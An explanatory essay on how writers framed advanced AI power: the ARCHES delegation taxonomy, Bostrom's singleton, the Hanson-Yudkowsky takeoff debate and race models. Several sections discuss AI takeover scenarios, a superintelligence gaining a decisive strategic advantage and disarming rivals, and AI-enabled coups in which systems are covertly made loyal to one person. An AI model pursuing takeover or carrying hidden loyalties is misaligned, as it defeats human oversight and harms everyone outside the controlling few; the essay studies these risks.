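# One AI or many, one controller or many: how writers before 2020 framed advanced AI, and what the 2020 delegation taxonomy added

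## Three things to count: AI systems, the people directing them, and the powers at the top

Since at least the 1990s, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have debated who would hold power in a world with AI far more capable than people. Some expected a single machine, or a single government or company controlling such a machine, to dominate. Others expected many machines, firms and states to keep competing. Much of the debate took place in essays, blog posts and technical reports, and each author used different terms.

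*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, June 2020) examines how twenty-nine directions of technical research could affect human survival. It groups them by how many people or institutions delegate a task to AI and how many AI systems receive it. Each number can be one or many, which gives four kinds of delegation.

Whether a scenario counts as "one" or "many" can depend on whether we count AI systems or the parties directing them. Fifty governments jointly running a single AI would be many parties with one system, while a single ruler commanding a million AIs would be one party with many systems.

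Engineers working for the fifty governments have to settle what the AI should do when its owners disagree, for instance over who gets a scarce vaccine first. The ruler's engineers don't have that problem, but they have to stop a million machines from getting in each other's way, and doing that well does nothing to protect the population from the ruler.

The third thing to count is the powers at the top, because the first two counts don't determine who has final authority in the world as a whole. The fifty governments might remain sovereign and be rivals in everything except this one project, and the ruler might govern the whole planet or only one middling country among two hundred.

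### Delegation and stakeholders

In delegation, humans hand a task to one or more AI systems that act for them. Critch and Krueger preferred this word to "assistance," which describes the relation from the machine's side, because they did not want their arguments to depend on a machine having a point of view. Their terms cover both plain tools and more agent-like systems, and keep responsibility with the humans. On their account, to delegate successfully, people must understand how a system works and what it will do, convey what it should do, and keep or regain control when understanding and instruction fail.

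In ARCHES, a stakeholder is a person who delegates to an AI system, or an institution so well aligned and organised internally that, from the system's position, a single human would be an adequate model of it. ARCHES describes when a real institution meets this condition as an open research question.

Suppose the fifty governments set up a council whose members vote, accept the result and send the AI one set of instructions. The council might then count as a single stakeholder, even though the AI itself hasn't changed. If each government keeps its own access and sends its own orders, there are fifty stakeholders. The number can also change over time. Critch and Krueger point out that the builders of a powerful system may never have discussed how to use it, perhaps because they doubted they would succeed, and that a team that had acted as one may split once the system works and the stakes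 rise. An autocrat's regime could split in the same way if ministers or generals began giving the AI orders of their own.

For counting, "stakeholder" is more useful in the narrow sense of someone who directs an AI system than in the everyday sense of anyone with something to lose. Critch and Krueger use the everyday sense in their preface, where they write that existential safety involves "many present and future stakeholders". In the narrow sense, the ruler's subjects are affected people but not stakeholders, because they have a great deal at stake but direct nothing. If being affected were enough, every sufficiently powerful AI would have eight billion stakeholders, and the number would not distinguish one case from another.

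### What counts as one AI system

AI systems are hard to count because a group of them can also count as one system. ARCHES defines an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, regardless of whether the units cooperate or who built them. The definition is deliberately loose so that it covers tools, agents and whole "societies of machines". By this definition alone, the ruler's million AIs would be a single AI system.

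Critch and Krueger add a rough criterion, operational separation, for telling one system from several. Algorithms count as multiple systems when they run on physically or virtually separate computing units, each with fast, high-capacity links among its own sensors, processors and actuators but comparatively thin links to the other units.

The number of AI systems is a matter of degree because it depends on how much information the machines can exchange. Suppose a ruler's AIs are a million drones. If one central computer takes in every camera feed and steers every motor, the fleet comes close to being a single system. If each drone decides for itself and occasionally sends its neighbours a short message, there are a million systems. Critch and Krueger accept that it can be useful to view a group of machines as one agent or as many, but they warn that treating separate units as a single agent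 would hide real problems, such as how much freedom to give each unit and how to divide the work. Even with one person in charge, machines that coordinate badly might produce dangerous waste or consume too much energy, while machines that coordinate unexpectedly well might be able to bargain collectively with states or large corporations.

Copies also make AI systems hard to count. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined software models of particular human brains, which he called uploads and later writing calls emulations, or ems. Copying an upload produces two minds that are identical for a moment, then diverge as their experiences differ. If the copies run on separate hardware, they are two systems from the start by the standard of operational separation, but someone counting different sets of values might reasonably count one, at least for a while.

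Hanson's uploads also earn wages, take out loans and decide whether to copy themselves, so it is not obvious whether to count them as people who delegate tasks or as machines that receive them. Critch and Krueger mention emulations only to set aside the question of whether they count as human. A practical definition of an AI system is one or more automated decision-making units that it makes sense to treat as a single thing for the question at hand.

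### Powers at the top

The count of top-level powers comes from an older source, Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A top-level power is any decision-making agency, whether human, artificial or mixed, that has no other agency above it. A singleton has one such power, unlike a world of sovereign states, which has many.

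Bostrom defines a singleton by its powers, whatever its form. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify. Bostrom adds that a singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does. One power at the top is therefore compatible with any number of AI systems and any number of people directing them.

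The imagined cases below show how the three counts come apart.

| Arrangement | AI systems | Stakeholders | Top-level powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty sovereign governments run one AI, each sending its own orders | 1 | 50 | Many |
| A unified world federation runs one AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The ruler of one country commands a million separate AIs | 1,000,000 | 1 | Many |
| A world dictator commands a million separate AIs | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
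| Citizens of a world republic each direct an AI of their own | Billions | Billions | 1 |
| One AI that nobody directs and nobody can stop | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row has a zero because Bostrom's possible singletons include a superintelligent machine powerful enough that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. The four kinds of delegation in ARCHES all start with at least one human stakeholder, so the grid has no cell for a machine that no one directs any longer, although the loss of human control is one of the main concerns of ARCHES.

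### Alignment and takeoff

Critch and Krueger describe alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well by the values of another entity, which may be a human, an institution or humanity as a whole. They reprint an early illustration from 1960 by Norbert Wiener, widely regarded as the founder of cybernetics, in which a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity does exactly what its program specifies but not what its owner wants. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner may go bankrupt before realising that production should have stopped months earlier.

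An AI is aligned with particular people or institutions, so alignment depends on how many stakeholders there are. A million AIs could be perfectly aligned with a single ruler and still be disastrous for that ruler's subjects. If fifty governments disagree, it is unclear what an AI perfectly aligned with them would do. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that alignment with many stakeholders is hard to define. When they classify the most dangerous systems, they set this difficulty aside and call such a system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment.

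Alignment is also easy to confuse with the number of powers at the top. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished a 2008 online argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one post, Hanson listed conditions that would leave one competitor far ahead of all the others, and he titled the list "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky, who used "Friendly" to describe an AI with benevolent goals, objected that a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. He thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title. Hanson apologised and changed his wording.

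Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It may be fast or slow, and it may be local, with one project leaving everyone else behind, or spread out, with many firms and countries advancing more or less together. Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff rested on self-improvement. People have spent thousands of years improving their tools and methods, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI able to rewrite its own code would be improving its own ability to make improvements, and each gain could make the next one easier.

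Speed and location are separate matters, though the most famous scenario, in which one machine overtakes the whole world, is both fast and local. A later retelling, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, places Hanson on the gradual side and compares the change he expected to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with various people improving various technologies over decades or centuries. The word "gradual" can mislead, because in 2008 Yudkowsky took Hanson to be projecting an economy that doubles every month, which would multiply output about four thousand times in a year. If thousands of firms shared in that growth, the takeoff would be both very fast and spread out. Hanson himself separated the two matters when he complained that Yudkowsky's theory had implications for growth rates but, so far, none for "transition inequality", meaning how unevenly the gains would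 be shared.

The location of takeoff most directly affects the number of top-level powers. A project that left every rival far behind might gain power over all of them, while a spread-out takeoff makes that harder. Location does not determine the number of AI systems or the number of people directing them, because the winning project might run one system or many, and it might answer to its founder, a government or a council of fifty.

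### The texts, in order of date

The works that matter most for these questions span twenty-six years.

- 1994: Hanson works out what happens to population and wages if software copies of human minds become cheap.
- 2004: Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes an AI that acts on the combined wishes of humankind.
- 2006: A philosophy journal prints Bostrom's essay on the singleton, which grew out of informal remarks he had published in 2002.
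- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky argue over whether one AI project could suddenly outrun the world.
- 2013: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that race to build the first AI and can gain ground by skimping on safety.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* considers both a single dominant power and a world in which several remain.
- 2016: Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which emulations do most of the work.
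- 2019: Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictures general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services instead of a single mind.
- 2019: Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes people losing control without any one machine seizing it.
- 2020: Critch and Krueger cross the number of human stakeholders with the number of AI systems.

Sorting the earlier texts by stakeholders and systems applies the 2020 taxonomy retrospectively. The earlier writers were answering other questions, and some of what they wrote fits the taxonomy badly. Bostrom, for example, allowed that a singleton might form if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, since the values and their adherents together would be an "agency" in his broad sense. His definition doesn't specify how many stakeholders that world has, because he was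 asking whether a civilisation could solve its global coordination problems, and the number did not matter for that question. Writers who left one of these numbers unstated had not necessarily confused it with another.

An earlier idea that resembles a later one doesn't have to be its source. Hanson described crowds of artificial minds long before 2020, and Critch and Krueger knew his 2016 book, but they cite it in connection with what constitutes a human being, which is no evidence that his crowds of minds inspired their categories. Shared words are also weak evidence. Bostrom's essay uses "multipolar" for a world in which opposing agencies hold significant power. Critch and Krueger contrast a "multi-polar" development path with a policy of building at most one very powerful AI system, so in that passage the word refers to the number of machines.

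## Bostrom's singleton: one decision-making agency at the highest level

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and applied it to a world with a single top-level power. That power must be able both to protect its supremacy and to control its domain. A world government that could raise taxes everywhere but might fall to an armed revolt would fail the first requirement, and an unbeatable alliance that could not settle a border dispute between its own members would fail the second.

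Whether an arrangement is a singleton also depends on who else is within reach. Bostrom writes that a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to reach Earth. An independent colony on Mars could therefore end a singleton on Earth even if nothing on Earth changed. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

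### Six examples

Bostrom's examples differ in whether they need AI and in whether anyone is in charge.

| Example | Does it need AI? | Is there a central body? |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic world republic | No | Yes, an elected government |
| World dictatorship | No | Yes, the dictator's government |
| Friendly superintelligent machine | Yes | Yes, the machine |
| "Transcending upload" that dominates the world | It needs a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent | Yes, the upload |
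| Convergence of all advanced cultures on the same values | No | No |
| Universal, self-enforcing moral code | No | No |

The moral code would spread through self-interest, because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. While followers are few, an outsider loses little by staying out. Once they are numerous and can tell who complies, joining becomes the better choice, and each new follower strengthens the incentive for the remaining outsiders to join. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society, so a code that only forbade lying would not qualify, even if everyone followed it.

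Bostrom sets no such condition for convergence on shared values, though it probably needs one. If everyone on Earth valued their own family's safety above all else, they would share a value and still fight over a scarce medicine. Even people who want the same outcome can get in each other's way if they don't know what the others will do. Under the stricter test in the EA Forum entry on the term, humanity must behave "roughly like a coherent agent". Shared values meet that test only if they lead people to act together.

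Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic", even when it is a machine. A superintelligence could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, leave everything else alone, and be almost undetectable in daily life. It might increase the diversity of the society under it if that helped it reach its goals. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the vices of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity and micromanagement. People living under such a machine might found companies, hold elections and quarrel about politics much as they do now, but they could not remove it.

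### Coordination problems and the eggs in one basket

Bostrom gives these very different arrangements one name because he thinks they can all solve global coordination problems. In such a problem, each party does what makes sense given what the others are doing, and everyone ends up worse off than they could have been.

Arms races are his most familiar example. Two rival states might both be safer if neither built a new weapon, yet each has reason to build it, to keep up with the other or get ahead. The race is costly even if war never comes, and Bostrom was especially worried about future weapons based on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. A singleton could enforce a ban on the weapon.

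The race to colonise space has the same structure. Bostrom cites a 1998 model by Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, competing colonisers would use up the resources of space in the race, because a colony that saved its resources would lose territory to one that used everything for speed. Competition could also push evolution towards outcomes that nobody would choose, and a singleton could change which traits succeed. Bostrom discussed this danger at greater length elsewhere.

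Extreme inequality is a stranger case because the disaster and the remedy can both be singletons. Bostrom imagines a state, an elite group or one individual gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. The winner might then form a singleton. His remedy is a singleton created before anyone gains the advantage, which could share the benefits more fairly. The argument therefore supports creating one only if the people who do so are better than those who would otherwise have won.

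Bostrom claims only that such problems "may be unsolvable" while many independent agencies remain at the top, and states have solved some of them without a singleton. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted its members' trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. This gave outsiders a reason to join, much as Bostrom's moral code would. That approach works when members can detect cheating and punish it before it does much harm. The argument for a singleton is strongest in harder cases, such as a secret weapons programme that might give its owner permanent superiority.

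Bostrom also raises an objection to set against these benefits. If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, whereas a divided world can limit the damage from one failed state. With a singleton, he writes, "All the eggs are in one basket." In a divided world, competitors may overtake the failed state, other states may intervene, and some of its people can leave. Technology and ideas seep in from abroad, and more successful societies give reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton would lack these checks because there would be no other states or societies outside it.

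Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately preserving a variety of societies within itself. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the variety would last only as long as the singleton allowed it. He also warns that building a singleton by force in a world of strong rivals could be dangerous, and so could trying to stop one from forming.

### The singleton hypothesis

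The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called it an open question but thought it more likely true than not.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that a singleton will eventually form, with no deadline. If the chance of one forming were 5 per cent each century, the chance that at least one had formed after fifty centuries would be about 92 per cent. On that reasoning the hypothesis looks nearly certain, but only if the chance per century does not shrink towards zero. It might shrink if independent colonies spread through space before anyone had united the Earth, since Bostrom's definition requires that no independent power be within reach.

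Bostrom begins his case with history. People have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently through multinational organisations and regional alliances. If this trend continues, it would lead to a single unit.

The recent steps are the weakest part of this argument. The United Nations cannot levy taxes, and any of five permanent members can veto the Security Council's substantive decisions, so it has neither of the powers a singleton requires. Its membership has grown from 51 states in 1945 to 193, largely because empires broke up into smaller political units. Many earlier states also grew by conquering neighbours or uniting against them, and that pressure fades as a state runs out of neighbours. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and that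 another catastrophe could build support for further integration. He also allows that, if a singleton would do more harm than good, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely.

Bostrom also argues that technology could help a singleton form, through better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, faster communication and AI. Some of this needs no breakthrough. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government, and found recurring features such as mass data integration, heavy reliance on automation and gaps in oversight. These features did not correspond neatly to the kind of government, and they did not necessarily depend on advanced or accurate AI. However, the paper compares control within countries, and a tool that strengthens every government equally would not reduce the number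 of governments.

Bostrom points out that cryptography works against the hypothesis. If people encrypt their messages and transactions, a central authority cannot easily read them, and this matters more as more of life moves online. He limits the point to singletons that rely on strong central control. Encryption would do little to stop cultures from converging on the same values, and it might even help a moral code spread under a hostile government.

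The third support is a technological lead. An agency that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why even a small lead might matter. If two economies double every ten years and one is a year ahead, it stays about 7 per cent larger. If growth is super-exponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, the percentage gap widens even though both economies follow the same path.

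Suppose, for example, that output is proportional to one divided by the number of years left before some fixed date, and that the leader is one year ahead of the follower. When the follower has ten years left, the leader's output is about 11 per cent larger. When the follower has two years left, the leader's output is twice as large, and when the follower has fifteen months left, it is five times as large. No real economy could follow such a curve to the end, so the size of the final gap depends on where growth levels off.

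Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had so far been within a few months of one another in capability. She still thought the leader could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI began to accelerate its own development. A lag of a few months is serious once AI makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in years.

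A lead must also turn into control. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI would use military force to overthrow governments, and argues that seizing hard power is much harder than many people suggest. Cotra answers that militaries may come to depend entirely on AI for defense against other AI-run militaries. An attacker who controlled that AI would already be inside the armed forces and would not have to defeat them.

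The owner of a lead might also decline to use it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, discussed in a 2026 podcast how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. The podcast also covered whether America might then lock its rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Avi Parrack, who researched the subject at Forethought, expects the United States to build the capability but not use it.

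Bostrom's last point is that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. His hypothesis would be true even if the singleton later collapsed, but stability determines how much its formation matters. A singleton that collapsed after thirty years would be a passing episode, while a bad one that could never collapse would cause a permanent loss.

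*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a companion to an article its author wrote with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, gives reasons to doubt that automated rule would be stable. Dictators cannot fully trust their subordinates, and the able ones are the most dangerous, so dictators often choose loyal mediocrities and govern badly. Using AI to watch or replace officials would leave the ruler dependent on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain it, whose work the ruler cannot judge. These engineers can decide which warnings reach the ruler and delay the ones that matter. The essay calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and sometimes replaced them.

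Officials can also resist being watched. The essay's example is Zero Trust, a Chinese monitoring system that combined records from over 150 state databases and picked out 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from foreign companies, which could cut them off. A world government would have no foreign suppliers, but it would still need engineers. So the argument depends on whether AI systems can one day maintain themselves. The author assumes they cannot for the foreseeable future, but reports meeting a prominent AI researcher who expected AI systems to become fully autonomous soon.

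### Whom the singleton serves: the case of AI-enabled coups

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton may be good, bad or neutral. The *Singleton* entry on LessWrong, an online forum where many of these ideas developed, notes that a singleton might destroy a civilisation on coming to power. The definition concerns only how many powers there are at the highest level, so a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship both qualify.

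The possibility of tyranny has received more attention as AI has improved. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can refuse. AI that surpassed human experts and could both do office work and operate robots might replace them all. Forethought expects that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if each copy used computation as efficiently as a human brain.

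The report identifies three dangers. Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves. For example, a head of state could insist that military robots obey his orders, without anyone specifying what they should do if those orders are illegal. Leaders could also install secret loyalties. The chief executive of an AI company might order its internal systems to make the next generation covertly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems the army had bought and tested. Finally, a few people could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves, including weapons design and hacking.

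These dangers reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. Automating part of an army might be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Exclusive access is already a practical question. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* examines Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic decides which organisations may use powerful capabilities to protect important infrastructure. According to the post, Anthropic is by all accounts behaving responsibly, but it is concerning that one private institution distributes strategically important capabilities by its own criteria. This is far from a coup, but it shows how a few people can come to make such decisions without anyone planning to seize power.

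A coup in one country would not create a singleton, but Forethought suggests that very rapid AI development might give the leading country such dominance that whoever seized its government could effectively control the rest of the world. This argument relies on the same technological lead as Bostrom's and faces the same obstacles, including rivals with nuclear weapons. If coup leaders did gain such control, they might stay in power indefinitely by using AI to preserve and pursue their goals. The world would then have one or a few stakeholders, millions of AI systems and a single top-level power.

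In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, originally published in Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure is rough because it combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Most of the risk involved a head of government. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company were put lower, at about 8 per cent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The 23 per cent figure is not quite the probability of a singleton, since two dozen people could be divided between rival powers.

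Some people under such rule might not notice it. In an interview for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters grow rich while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Bostrom's definition concerns effective control, so oligarchs who ruled the whole world this way would be a singleton regardless of the constitution.

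AI aligned with the oligarchs would not prevent this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated nor widely spread AI power as automatically safe, but holds that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. Anyone predicting catastrophe must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The failure of correction is easier to explain for a singleton, because it can be corrected only from within.

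Forethought's proposals aim to keep correction from within possible. It wants AI projects to share their capabilities with several independent parties, and governments to buy military AI from several providers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises against merging AI development into one project unless other risks make that necessary. A country that adopted all these measures would have more people in control of its AI but still only one government. A world federation could also adopt them and remain a singleton.

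## Many developers, one winning AI: the takeoff debate and the race model

Bostrom's case for a singleton relied partly on a technological lead that nobody else could close. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether AI could give a small project such a lead. They debated it in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014.

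Yudkowsky thought one project could get far ahead of its rivals, because an AI that kept improving itself might become able to take over the world within weeks or even hours. The project would not need a large staff, because the AI would do the research. Rivals whose AIs could not yet improve themselves would still advance at human speed.

### UberTool and the computer mouse

Hanson compared this idea to an imaginary company called UberTool. Toolmakers use tools, so a better tool can help make a better tool. UberTool plans to spend millions repeatedly improving a set of tools, keeping the main results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would persuade them, as venture capitalists, that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history had been large enough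 to change the growth rate of the world economy.

He thought the closest thing to a real UberTool was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated a working mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century before almost anyone else, and he had a plan for self-improvement and a skilled team to carry it out. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its ideas spread around the world, but its tools do not seem to have made the team itself radically more productive, even at improving tools.

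Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software.

Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to a weak feedback loop. He focused mostly on what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. A mouse speeds up an engineer's editing but does not make the engineer better at inventing, whereas self-improvement would make an AI better at inventing. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and the two never agreed on whether an AI would gain more from its earlier successes than a human team with good tools.

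They also drew on different parts of history. Yudkowsky pointed to the human brain, which put our species far ahead of every other. Hanson accepted that some early innovations had one overwhelming winner, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. But farming and industry had produced much less unequal results, which he attributed mainly to information becoming easier to copy.

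Farming can spread because hunters can learn it from their neighbors, but a chimpanzee cannot acquire a human brain by watching a human. AI software resembles a brain in that its abilities sit inside one system, but it is also a file, so a thief with enough computers can run a stolen copy. The size of a developer's lead may therefore depend as much on secrecy and security as on the strength of its AI's self-improvement.

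Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best firm in an industry pulls ahead. Leads grow when past wins make future wins easier, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when a valuable resource is easy to seize and defend. They shrink when firms need supplies from one another, when rivals can see what the leader is doing, and when shared standards help them use what they see. Adding competitors narrows the gap between the best and the second best, but widens the gap between the best and the average. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added several, including the possibility of one AI taking over poorly defended computers across the internet and then keeping other AIs out.

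They disagreed about which of these conditions would hold for AI, and especially about whether a few design choices matter far more than the rest. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes Hanson as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one choice of architecture, the overall plan of a system, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. That experience had ended twenty years earlier. Yudkowsky later wrote that AI based on deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, had advanced much faster and earlier in the 2010s than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. But fast progress across a whole field does not show that one project will get ahead of the others.

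### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared how long a takeoff lasts with how far behind the second project is. He called a takeoff fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, and slow if it takes many years or decades. If the second project is six months behind and takeoff lasts a week, the first project finishes long before the second one starts. If takeoff lasts twenty years instead, the two projects go through it at almost the same time.

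To estimate how far apart rivals usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
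| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb runs to the 1955 Soviet test of a design comparable to the American one. Counting the simpler device the Soviets tested in 1953 would cut the lag to about nine months. Either way, the lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom concluded that two projects were very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff together, that several probably would go through a slow one together, and that either outcome was possible in a moderate takeoff.

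All six technologies required expensive hardware, so Bostrom also offered a closer comparison from mathematics. British government cryptographers knew two of the most important ideas in public-key encryption by the early 1970s, a few years before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. This lead in pure ideas gave the British nothing like control over their rivals.

Two projects can also go through takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart, if progress speeds up along the way. Bostrom writes the speed of progress as:

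rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each improvement increases the effort behind the next.

In one of his illustrations, people working at a steady rate double a system's capability every eighteen months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and the system becomes a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months. This assumes that the system keeps getting easier to improve as it becomes more capable, which could not continue near physical limits.

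Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its rival is six months behind. The leader finishes in month twelve, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen. For the three months in between, the leader has a superintelligence while the rival's system still depends mainly on human researchers. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The leader could use those months to disable the rival project.

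KatjaGrace notes that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from outside the AI, and much of it may come from the rest of the world. If so, the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar speed, which would help rivals keep up during those nine months.

A leader also has to prevent copying. Bostrom suggests that copying may get harder when a follower falls too far behind, just as a cyclist who drops off the back of a group loses the shelter of the riders in front. An AI that ran its own development might leak less information than a human organisation, because its parts need not have private interests and no competitor could bribe them.

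### Objections from economics

Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting view to Katja Grace's guide, thought a small group was unlikely to win this way. A technology is usually worth more when more people use it, so its owners tend to sell or license it, and it spreads. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A team with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain, so this obstacle shrinks as AI companies grow.

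One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can steal the world's resources or neutralise its armies. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments seemed more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's property than to let the firm steal the world's resources without serious consequences.

KatjaGrace adds that an AI could be far more productive than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. If a company sells its system to ten thousand customers and adapts each copy to its buyer's goals, power remains divided even though one developer's design has won.

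### Would the winner take over?

Bostrom treats the decision to form a singleton as a separate step. His example is the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and could, in theory, have used its monopoly to rule the world. Some prominent intellectuals, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the great powers would have given up their vetoes in nuclear matters. Stalin rejected it because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

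Human groups hold back from seizing power for several reasons. Most people would not stake everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and successful revolutions often disappoint the people who started them. Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then turn on the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five on the remaining fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

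Bostrom argues that these restraints might not work on a superintelligent AI. It might be willing to gamble, it might predict the results of a takeover more confidently, and a single agent has no fellow conspirators to fear. With a large enough lead, it might also be able to disarm everyone at little cost. But the point about conspirators applies only if the AI is one agent. An AI running as thousands of copies whose goals had drifted apart could face the same problem as the hundred people.

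The winning project might also have any number of people in charge. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and building operators. The scientists and engineers who designed the atomic bomb were controlled by the army, which took direction from the American government, which answered to voters who made up about a tenth of the world's adults. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project they thought was close to takeoff. If a government then gave the AI one consistent set of instructions, that government would count as a single stakeholder under the ARCHES definition, however many citizens had elected it.

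### A decisive lead in a slow takeoff

Many critics of this story expected something more like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, with growth spread across many firms and countries. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, accepted that premise but still estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

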